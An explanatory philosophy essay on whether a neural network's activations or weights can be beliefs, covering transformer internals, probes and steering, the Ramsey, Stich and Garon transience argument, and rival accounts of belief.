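# Can the internal states of a neural network be beliefs or representations?

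## What are activations, weights, representations and beliefs?

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, answer questions so fluently that people readily explain their answers by what the model believes, as they would with a person. Well before these models existed, philosophers were asking whether any state inside a network could be a belief.

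You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used this example to argue against the suggestion that a network's beliefs are its momentary patterns of activity. To say which state of a network, if any, could be like your belief about kangaroos, we first need to know what states a network has.

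### Units, weights and activations

Each unit in a network takes on a number, its activation. Every connection between units has a strength, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Suppose two units with activations of 1 and 0.5 feed into a third through weights of 2 and −1, and the third has a bias of −0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so the third unit's activation is 1. If a different input changes the first unit's activation to 0, the total falls to −1 and the third unit's activation is 0. The new input changes the activations of the first and third units while the weights and bias stay the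 same.

An activation pattern is the set of values that a network's units take while it processes one input. The weights (from here on the word includes the biases) come from training. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), training needs a loss function, which measures how badly the network does at its task, and an algorithm that adjusts the weights a little after each example to reduce the loss. Over millions or billions of examples, the network becomes good at the task. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so a question about kangaroos and a question about tax law produce different activations with the same weights.

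This difference shaped how researchers talked about networks early on. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whom Ramsey and colleagues quote, wrote that the weights "are usually regarded as encoding the system's knowledge."

### How a language model computes

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. The model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" and "aardvark" low ones.

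The computation begins with a table that supplies a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At first the vector depends only on which token it is (and in some designs on its position). A stack of layers then revises it, and each layer does so by addition. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified and without a rescaling step that they also leave out, layer *l* does this to the vectors *x*:

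$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this picture of the transformer standard. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

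Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual vector by three sets of weights to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query of the current token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and blends the values in those proportions:

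$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{blend}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and softmax is the function that produces the proportions. One more multiplication by weights puts the blend into a form that the head can add to the stream. (Engineers often call the proportions *A* "attention weights". They are activations in the present sense, because the model works them out afresh for every input.)

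The feed-forward step processes each token separately. It is a small, ordinary neural network with a layer of units that follow the formula given earlier. After its last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace how a language model processes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Feed-forward layers there combine the two names into something specific to Michael Jordan, which brings up an association with basketball that training left in the weights. Another head carries this association to "plays", where it makes "basketball" the likely next word. Before the prompt arrives, the link between Jordan and basketball exists only in what the weights would do with such a prompt. During processing, it briefly exists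 as a pattern of activity. This looks much like what happens when someone mentions kangaroos and something you know about them comes to mind, and much of the debate is about how far the similarity goes.

To write a whole answer, the model picks a probable token, appends it to the text and runs again. To avoid reprocessing the entire text for each token, the program keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key–value cache. Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values that are 128 numbers long, so the cache holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that these numbers add no information to the residual stream, because every key and value can in principle be recomputed from it. But they stay available for as long as a conversation runs, so "momentary" doesn't quite describe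 all of a language model's activations. A new conversation starts without them. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the model then begins in the same state as always, with no memory of earlier prompts.

### Propositions, attitudes and beliefs

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) describes it as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Belief in this sense doesn't require reflection or imply doubt, so you believe, for example, that you have a head.

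People believe propositions, which are the contents that sentences express and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in English and German. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as belief, hope or fear. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else may fear that it does.

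David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding a network requires knowing both the propositions it represents and its attitudes toward them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts does not show which. If a system represents that an earthquake has occurred, we also need to know whether this is part of its model of the world or one of its goals.

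The kangaroo example depends on a further distinction, between having a belief and having it in mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent, meaning active at that moment. The rest of the time it is dispositional, like a sleeper's belief that Paris is in France. A dispositional belief is similar to the solubility of salt in a dry jar, which is a fact about what the salt would do in water. On this usage, your belief about kangaroos was dispositional an hour ago and is occurrent now.

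Not everyone accepts that the passing thought is a belief. If to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, a thought may be a sign of the belief without being an instance of it. Chalmers suggests the word "judgment" for the active state. Dispositional belief can also be confused with implicit belief. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, presumably without storing a separate record of each. Some writers call these implicit beliefs dispositional too, but what makes a belief implicit is whether the mind stores the item at all, not whether the item is in use.

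### What counts as a representation

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Philosophers call the physical state the vehicle and what it represents the content. Different vehicles can have the same content. For example, "kangaroos are marsupials" means the same thing painted on a wall, where it may last for decades, as it does written in sand, where it may last until the next tide. The objection that activation patterns are too brief to be beliefs is about the vehicle, so it leaves open whether a brief pattern can have the same content as a lasting belief. Ordinary talk blurs this distinction, because "a belief" can mean either the proposition that somebody believes or the state of believing it.

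Machine-learning researchers generally use "representation" more loosely than philosophers do. According to Millière and Buckner, they often apply it to any activation pattern that correlates with some feature of the input, or that merely comes between one layer and the next. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), for instance, introduces the residual stream as "the representation passed between transformer layers", which doesn't require the stream to be about anything. Chalmers explicitly sets this usage aside. Most philosophers require that the pattern carry information about something, that the system use that information, and that there be some standard by which the pattern could be mistaken. This difference causes confusion. A paper may report "representations of truth" on evidence that would satisfy an engineer, and a philosopher may read it as having found something close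 to belief.

### Chalmers's assignment

Chalmers proposes a simple mapping in which activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. A network's standing belief that kangaroos are marsupials would then be encoded in its weights, and the judgment it makes to that effect while processing a question about kangaroos would be encoded in its activations. This fits the time scales well, since weights persist through use and most activations do not.

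It is a starting hypothesis rather than a result. Chalmers states it in two parenthetical remarks, near a "roughly speaking", and doesn't argue for it. The idea behind it is older than language models. Ramsey and colleagues considered and rejected the proposal that lasting beliefs are a network's dispositions to produce activation patterns. Either half of the hypothesis could be false while the other is true. Activations might carry plenty of information without any of it amounting to a judgment, and the weights might produce all the right answers about kangaroos even if no part or aspect of them is the belief about kangaroos in particular. The cache is also hard to classify, because it holds activations that can go unused for much of a conversation and then affect an answer.

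We can test the assignment without first deciding whether networks have minds. Chalmers introduces "generalized propositional attitudes" for this purpose, a category broad enough to include a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. Whether a state in this category should be called a "belief" is a further question.

### Probes and steering

Much of the evidence about language models comes from two techniques. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. The commonest kind is linear. It takes an activation vector *h* and computes

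$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is the same arithmetic as a single unit's, so a linear probe amounts to one extra unit that the experimenter attaches from outside. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, records an activation vector for each, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The test is whether the probe also sorts statements that played no part in its training. If it does, *w* gives a candidate for a truth direction, a line in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

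The probe receives the network's activations, not the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether somebody believes the claim they are thinking about. Probes can also target particular facts. Chalmers describes work from 2021 in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network text about a miniature world and trained probes to determine from its activations whether, say, the key was in the chest.

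A successful probe shows that the information is there to extract. It does not show that the network makes any use of it, and with thousands of numbers to draw on, a probe may latch onto something that merely tends to accompany truth in the examples. Steering goes some way toward filling this gap. Here the researcher changes the activations during processing and watches what happens to the output. In the simplest version, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adopts, one adds a fixed vector *v* to the residual stream:

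$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength. A common way to get *v* is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the traits for which researchers have found suitable directions. If pushing along a direction changes the output as expected from its supposed meaning, that is evidence that later layers respond to that direction. This evidence is limited because later layers process the whole altered state, not only the added vector, and the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

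Steering does not change the weights, so once the researcher stops adding the vector, a new conversation runs just as it would have before. A linear probe on the residual stream reads only the activations the model produces while processing a given text. If Chalmers's assignment is right, both techniques deal directly with something like judgments, and a standing belief about kangaroos would affect the activations they read or change only when the text led the model to use it.

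## Why would a momentary activation pattern not be a belief?

In their main argument, which is about storage, Ramsey and colleagues claim that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then people have no beliefs. Some critics answered that the beliefs might lie in the network's activations. Ramsey and colleagues reply in one paragraph of their paper, using the kangaroo example to rule that out.

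### What people assume about beliefs

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory and identify three of its assumptions about beliefs. Beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one separately, and that one can be active while another is idle. They also have meaning, and they cause other beliefs, and eventually actions, because of that meaning. Together, these assumptions are called propositional modularity.

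Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This description isn't puzzling. It implies only that someone with the necessary background knowledge can gain or lose this one belief while keeping the rest. The belief still depends on others, since a person who had never heard of cars or refrigerators couldn't have it.

Even that assumption is a little too strong. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, discusses a version in which Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He must then also have forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, which we ordinarily count as further beliefs. So Henry loses a small cluster of beliefs. Egan accepts the assumption with this amendment, which makes little difference to the argument because a network would still need some way to lose the cluster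 and keep everything else.

Discreteness also means that a belief or desire can be present without affecting what a person does. For example, Alice might want to send some e-mail and also want to talk to a research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. People assume that there is a fact about which desire took her there today. It may have been both, or it may have been only the desire to talk to the assistant, even though the e-mail would have brought her in if the assistant had been away.

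Psychologists had built these assumptions into their models of memory. In semantic networks like those Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed around 1970, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. The modeller can delete "Cats have paws" by removing its node and links, leaving the rest unchanged. When the model answers a question, activation spreads along the links, and the search may end without reaching the "Cats have paws" node. The modeller can therefore tell which memories helped produce an answer.

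### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues contrast the semantic network with neural networks that meet three conditions. Storage is distributed, so each weight helps encode many facts and each fact depends on many weights. The hidden units, which lie between input and output, don't individually stand for anything easy to name. The modeller offers the network as a psychological theory of memory that competes with the semantic network. The argument doesn't apply to a modeller who thinks that the brain runs a semantic network and that the neural network merely shows how the neurons do it.

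They built Network A as an example. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. A statement goes in as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the property. For example, "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. The network computes the activations of its hidden and output units with the formula given earlier, using 68 connection strengths and 5 biases in all.

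The training set had sixteen statements, ten true (such as "Fish have gills") and six false (such as "Fish have fleas"). Training used back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and continued until the output was above .9 for every true statement and below .1 for every false one. When the trained network receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), presumably in hundredths, and the output is high. The network also generalised to new statements, giving a high output for "Cats have legs" and a low one for "Cats have scales".

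Network A plainly stores information about dogs, cats and fish in some sense, since it gives the right answers. But no part of it stores the fact that dogs have fur, because different statements use the same weights and hidden units. The eleventh input unit, for example, is on for nine of the sixteen statements, so its four outgoing weights affect the response to all nine, and every statement passes through the same four hidden units. In the semantic network, one can ask whether the node for "Cats have paws" took part in an answer. Ramsey and colleagues argue that "it simply makes no sense to ask" the corresponding question about Network A, because the same weights are at work whatever the input.

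They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". If a network stored propositions separately, B should be A with something added. Instead, B's weights differed from A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new statement.

The two networks also support a second argument, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested. Either network could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, and so could countless others with slightly longer or shorter training lists. Folk psychology treats the people who believe this as a group we can generalise about. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, the networks share nothing relevant that can be described in terms of units and weights.

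Back-propagation normally starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on identical lists may end up with different weights throughout. Widespread differences between networks A and B are therefore poor evidence about where, or whether, B stores the extra fact.

Network B also has an odd feature that the paper doesn't mention. In the codes as printed, the ninth and tenth digits are 0 in all sixteen original statements, and both are 1 in "Fish have eggs" (11110000 11001000). The eight weights leading out of those two input units are multiplying zero whenever the input is one of the original statements. Someone could change them to anything at all without affecting any of the sixteen original answers. Now suppose that person sets them so that, for each hidden unit *j* (with *w* for a weight, and the second subscript for the input unit it comes from),

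$$w_{j,9} + w_{j,10} = w_{j,11} + w_{j,12} + w_{j,14} + w_{j,15} + w_{j,16}$$

Each hidden unit then receives the same total for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have fleas", so the output for eggs drops to the low value that the network gives for fleas. Network B has forgotten that fish have eggs but nothing else from its training, which is more or less what happened to Henry.

The flaw is in the illustration more than in the argument. None of the sixteen original statements has its own input unit, so the same trick wouldn't work on them. The change would also affect the output for "Dogs have eggs", so the eight weights seem to have to do with eggs in general. Still, the example shows why a general look at the weights isn't enough to conclude that no fact can be lost alone. Even without spare digits, retraining a network with one answer reversed might well leave its other answers unchanged.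 Gaining and losing facts one at a time is therefore a weaker test than it seems, and the argument depends mostly on the claim about active and idle beliefs.

### Can something spread out be a cause?

Stich restated the argument in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). He argued that people assume there is usually a definite answer to whether a particular belief played a part in a particular episode, but that distributed networks provide no way to answer that question.

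The philosopher Andy Clark replied that we can tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate part for each belief, by asking what would have happened without it. Suppose you see a car crash and call the emergency services. You wouldn't have called if you hadn't believed there was a crash, but you would have called even if you hadn't believed that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause. Stich objected that this test fails whenever a cause has a backup, as in Alice's case. Suppose she went to the office because she wanted to see her research assistant. Without that desire she would have gone anyway, for the e-mail, so Clark's test gives the wrong result that the desire wasn't a cause. Backup causes are common, so this is a good objection to Clark's test, but it doesn't show that a distributed network contains no fact about which belief or desire was the cause, which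 a better test could find.

Egan attacks the reasoning at an earlier point. From the premise that a network has no separate part for each proposition, Ramsey and colleagues infer that no single proposition's representation plays a causal role in what the network does. That follows only if a representation has to be a separate part in order to cause anything, and they give no argument for this. A representation that involves the whole network might do its work as a whole. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists can rightly call a cause of the disease even if the chemical structures that make it up don't form a natural unit in biochemistry. (Egan also wrote that there was as yet no biochemical description of this gene. In fact biochemists had known for decades which change in haemoglobin causes the disease. But the point about levels of description doesn't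 depend on the example.)

Whether the comparison works depends on how folk psychology and the network model are related. The network has nothing corresponding to an idle belief, which matters if the two are rival theories at the same level, as the third condition on the models implies, but much less if folk psychology describes people at a higher level and leaves open what goes on underneath, as Egan holds. Egan has found a real gap in the argument, since a belief can be spread across a network and still have effects. Alice's case is still a difficulty, though, because it requires each belief to be active on some occasions and not others, as well as to have effects of some kind. Egan's reply doesn't say what in a distributed network would make that difference.

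### The transience argument

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether neural networks might store beliefs separately in a way that no one has yet worked out. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody inspecting the memory could find the sentence, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. They conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a similar encoding in neural networks, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their case. But they thought critics had to show that such an encoding was likely, not just possible.

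Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a small network of their own as a counterexample to the idea that when two representations share the same units and connections, one can't be active without the other. Egan, who had seen the work before it was published, describes a network in which a modeller can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is distributed. A toy network can show that this is possible, but we need experiments to find out how large trained models store facts.

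Other critics, including the computer scientist Gary Cottrell and the philosopher Adrian Cussins, suggested looking for discrete beliefs in the activation values of the hidden units. The four values that "Dogs have fur" produces in Network A's hidden units specify a point in a four-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Each proposition has its own point, and the network can be at only one point at a time. Every proposition therefore seems to have a discrete state, and the belief that dogs have fur could be the state of being at its point.

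The transience argument is the reply to this suggestion. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Beliefs typically last a long time, and people have them even when they are not using them.
2. A network has the activation pattern for a proposition only while that proposition is its input.
3. So an activation pattern doesn't last as beliefs typically do.
4. People have an enormous number of beliefs at the same time.
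5. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time.
6. So a network's activation patterns can't be present together as a person's beliefs are.
7. Therefore activation patterns are not plausible candidates for beliefs.

Steps 1 to 3 are about duration and steps 4 to 6 are about number, and either set could succeed without the other. If someone left "Dogs have fur" on Network A's input units for ten years, the hidden pattern would also last ten years, which is long enough for a belief. But the network would have no pattern for "Fish have gills" during that time, so if beliefs were patterns, it would have only one belief. Even if beliefs didn't have to last, you would still believe many things at once, while Network A would still have only one pattern.

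It is hard to deny that people talk about beliefs as typically lasting longer than a moment. The philosopher William Lycan remarked that a sleeper still has beliefs. Similarly, in a semantic network, the memory that cats have paws is a node with its links, which remain after the network has answered a question. Nobody would say that the activation spreading through them during the answer is that memory. But "typically" allows exceptions. You may believe that there is a fly on the window only until it leaves. If a belief can be that brief, then a pattern's brevity shows only that it isn't a typical belief, and a further argument is needed to show that it isn't a belief at all.

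Premise 5 is less secure than it looks. It relies on counting the activations of all the units together as one pattern, which is natural for a network with four hidden units that takes one statement at a time. But one large pattern can have many parts. A language model's vectors for different tokens, for instance, may carry information about different things, so the model might well represent several propositions at once. The suggestion still fails, because a person has far more beliefs at any moment than are in use. For large networks, though, the argument from number depends on idle beliefs, as the argument from duration does.

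The 1990 paper does not address another difficulty. Network A also has a hidden pattern for "Cats have gills", a statement to which it gives a low output. If the pattern for a proposition were the belief in that proposition, Network A would believe that cats have gills. Having the pattern is more like considering the proposition than believing it. Defenders of the suggestion could avoid this problem by counting only patterns that lead to a high output as beliefs, but those patterns would be just as brief.

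### How far the argument reaches

The transience argument is about the vehicle, so it leaves open what content an activation pattern has and how the pattern affects what the network does next. A pattern could still be a passing judgment, which is the role Chalmers gives to activations. Ramsey and colleagues rejected the proposal that standing beliefs are dispositions to produce patterns, on the grounds that the dispositions are not separately active. They did not argue against the other half of the proposal, that occurrent beliefs are the patterns themselves. Egan sees no reason why the two kinds of belief should have the same explanation. A network's weights and learning history might explain its standing beliefs, while its current activations might explain the beliefs active in a particular episode.

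Unlike the argument about storage, the transience argument doesn't depend on distributed weights. It depends only on activity disappearing when the input changes, so it applies even to a network with a separate unit for every concept. Activity disappears in Network A because it is a feed-forward network, in which activity runs from input to output and none is left over for the next input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism (the study of the mind by means of neural networks) reports the objection that such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory. If that is right, we can learn little from the absence of lasting patterns in Network A about networks that could be adequate models of a person.

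Ramsey and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about storage supports only a conditional claim: if distributed networks of this sort turn out to be the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They don't argue that the networks are the right account, and they point out that a reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the argument as a reason to reject the networks instead. They expected Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, both prominent critics of neural-network theories of mind, to like the argument for that reason.

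This made their position easy to defend. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, had doubted that networks like A could ever grow to handle hundreds of thousands of propositions. Other critics pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single remark, while Network A needs retraining to take in a new fact. Ramsey and colleagues replied to these objections but added that they didn't need to. If such networks are bad models of memory, the "if" part of the thesis is false, and standard logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true, so they would "win by default". That is correct, but a thesis that is true for this reason gives no evidence about whether people have beliefs.

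Language models have since settled the doubt about size. They have also partly resolved the complaint about learning, since a model can use a fact that it has encountered only once, in its prompt. But the weights stay fixed, so the new fact is present only in activations, which are too short-lived to count as beliefs under the transience argument.

### From "no belief found" to "no beliefs"

Even if human memory is a distributed network and nothing in it looks like a belief, that would not by itself establish eliminativism, the view that beliefs as folk psychology conceives them do not exist. A theory can be badly wrong about things that are real. Copernicus and Galileo showed that people had misunderstood how the planets move, not that the planets Ptolemy spoke of didn't exist. By contrast, when physicists came to understand heat as the motion of molecules, they concluded that caloric, the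 fluid they had once used to explain heat, did not exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* uses light and demons to make the same contrast. Physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation and kept talking about light, which philosophers call an ontologically conservative change. Doctors found nothing in schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome that they could identify with a demon and stopped talking about demons, which philosophers call an ontologically radical change.

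Ramsey and colleagues admit that no one has a general rule for deciding whether beliefs are more like the planets or more like caloric. They look through the new theory for anything that might be the old item. If everything there seems deeply different, as moving molecules do from an elastic fluid, they conclude that the old item doesn't exist. They call this "a judgment call".

A short reply about kangaroos matters to the whole argument because eliminativism follows only if every candidate for belief fails. Ramsey and colleagues could think of only three: separate parts of the network, activation patterns, and dispositions to produce patterns. If a critic could successfully defend any one of them, the networks would contain something to identify with beliefs, and the change of theory would be conservative.

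The last step also relies on a view about how words refer. Lycan thought that "belief" refers to some kind of information-bearing inner state, whatever science finds it to be, even if that state has only a few of the properties people usually ascribe to beliefs. On that view, discovering that beliefs are not functionally discrete would correct our idea of beliefs without showing that there are none. Ramsey and colleagues replied in a footnote that this view is far too generous, because by the same reasoning phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things give off, would exist and turn out to be oxygen.

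A year later Stich wrote that "this response to Lycan was a mistake". Eliminativists need a theory of reference to infer from "folk psychology says many false things about beliefs" that "there are no beliefs". One theory holds that a term refers to whatever fits nearly everything people say about it. Taken strictly, this would imply that almost nothing we talk about exists, since every theory we now accept probably contains some errors. On Lycan's theory, it is hard to see how we could ever conclude that something we talk about doesn't exist. In 1990 the three philosophers had assumed that the correct theory was somewhere between these two, but Stich now doubted that there was a correct theory.

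Stich's main evidence was a thought experiment in which you imagine giving up the claims of a theory you accept, one after another, and ask at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. He reported that most people who tried this ended up with no clear opinion. If the question has no answer, and if folk psychology is as wrong as eliminativists think, then "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. Stich admitted that he didn't have the data for a really persuasive defence, and a lack of clear intuitions is weak evidence that no answer exists. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the doubt is just as much a problem for someone who says that beliefs do exist. It doesn't affect the transience argument, which is about how long beliefs last and how many of them a person has at once, rather than about reference.

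## Does a belief have to last?

A person could believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials even if nothing in their head stayed the same for more than a minute, provided that they would have given the right answer whenever someone asked. The transience argument therefore works only if a belief is an inner state. If it is, that state must exist for as long as the person has the belief, so a pattern that comes and goes can't be it. But philosophers disagree about whether beliefs are inner states.

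Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that Ramsey and colleagues read too much into everyday talk. I can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whether or not he speaks a language. If propositional modularity means only that some machinery lets people gain and lose beliefs one at a time, a neural network might be that machinery, so finding one in the brain wouldn't refute it. If it means that the machinery itself is made of sentence-like pieces, a network could refute it, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that ordinary people assume this when they talk about beliefs. This modest result leaves open what beliefs are. The main philosophical accounts differ widely on that question, and not all of them require an inner item that lasts.

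### Beliefs as stored items

The persistence premise fits best with representationalism, the view that you believe something when your mind contains a representation of it that plays the right role in your thinking and action. Fodor was its best-known defender. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version in which the representations are built from parts, roughly as sentences are. For example, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a component for tigers. Someone who believes that tigers are orange and someone who hopes they are have the same kind of representation but relate to it differently.

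Philosophers often picture stored beliefs as sentences in a "belief box". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the picture because it suggests a single container, but they think the mind literally stores beliefs, in the same sense that a computer stores data. On their view, each stored belief has a corresponding item that persists between uses.

On this account, the transience argument succeeds against activation patterns because Network A computes each pattern afresh instead of retrieving a stored item.

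Even so, a representationalist should care more about whether the rest of a system can use a representation than about how long it lasts. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) lists what a strong representationalist is committed to: a representation with the right content is present, it is normally either there or not there, it causes actions and inferences because of its content, and particular representations do so on particular occasions. None of these commitments requires a representation to last for a minimum time. The short-lived belief about the fly on the window would qualify if your reasoning and action could use the representation while it lasted. A pattern that lasted ten years because nobody changed Network A's input would not qualify, since nothing else in the network could use it.

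The account also places few limits on how beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say it allows for "the most byzantine memory architectures". A representationalist can therefore accept that patterns aren't standing beliefs and still look for stored items in the weights.

### Beliefs as dispositions

According to the main rival account, dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. In Gilbert Ryle's early version, from 1949, believing that the ice is dangerously thin means being disposed to say so without hesitation and to draw conclusions from it, but also to skate warily, to shudder and to imagine disasters.

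Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops this with the idea of a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief. If you believe there is beer in your fridge, you will tend to look there when you want one, say there is beer if a friend asks, feel surprised if you open the door and find none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. Having the belief means matching the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Joe, who is stingy, may believe there is beer in the fridge and deny it to every visitor. His stinginess explains the denials, so they don't count against his having the belief.

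Each disposition corresponds roughly to a conditional statement that if a certain trigger occurs, a certain response is likely. The disposition persists between uses in the sense that this conditional remains true. Nothing has to be stored sentence by sentence, and Schwitzgebel explicitly rejects the idea of an inner "warehouse".

A dispositionalist agrees that an activation pattern isn't a belief, because the pattern is at most a manifestation of the belief, as dissolving is a manifestation of solubility. How long the pattern lasts doesn't matter, since dissolving still wouldn't be solubility if it took a year. Dispositions don't have to last either. Schwitzgebel mentions Carlos, who is disposed *today* to get angry if his car doesn't start, and he may be calmer tomorrow.

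The argument from number is weaker. A network can have only one overall activation pattern at a time, but it can have any number of dispositions at once. Even when idle, Network A is disposed to give a high output for "Dogs have fur" and for "Fish have gills". So if beliefs are dispositions, a network can have many at once.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions don't explain enough. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to behave likewise produces no behaviour without a mental event. They also cite a 1956 experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group had a more complicated representation of the task, with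 negations that took time to process. A dispositionalist can add "slow at sorting" to the description of what those people believed, but this only records the result without explaining it.

This seems to me a good reason to want representations in a psychological theory. It is a weaker reason to think that believing *is* having representations, because Schwitzgebel is explaining when it is correct to describe somebody as believing something, and that description can be correct whatever the mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reply that we should identify belief with whatever appears in the best explanations. On either view, something lasting must keep the dispositions in place, and the dispute is over whether it must consist of separate items. Whether a network's dispositions are discrete enough to be beliefs is a further problem.

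### Beliefs as the best interpretation

A third approach starts with someone trying to interpret a believer. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined having to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from only the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had set a similar problem the year before, but as Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour to go on. For Dennett, something has particular beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires reliably predicts what it does. These positions are versions of interpretationism, the view that to believe something is, roughly, to be best explained as believing it.

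Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's definition that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if it, along with your other beliefs, were true. This definition ties beliefs to desires, so a single action can fit different combinations of the two. Someone who walks to the fridge may want beer and believe there is beer in it, or want milk and believe there is milk in it. We would need to see more behaviour to tell which, such as what the person does on finding only milk.

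On interpretationism, then, the pattern of behaviour has to extend over time, but no inner item has to match each belief. Versions of the view differ on whether the behaviour must actually occur. If only actual behaviour counts, a creature that existed for a second would leave an interpreter almost nothing to interpret, and there might be no fact about what it believed. If the interpreter may also consider what the creature *would* have done, a second could be enough. Counting what it would have done brings interpretationism close to dispositionalism, and Stalnaker's definition already uses the word "disposed".

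The transience argument has little bearing on interpretationism, since interpretationists never proposed that a belief was an activation pattern. But someone could still require beliefs to persist in an agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that language models working as agents can break a software task into steps, write the code, test it and revise a failed plan, which is natural to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. However, they note that each session starts afresh, so the agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs, and they count this against the description.

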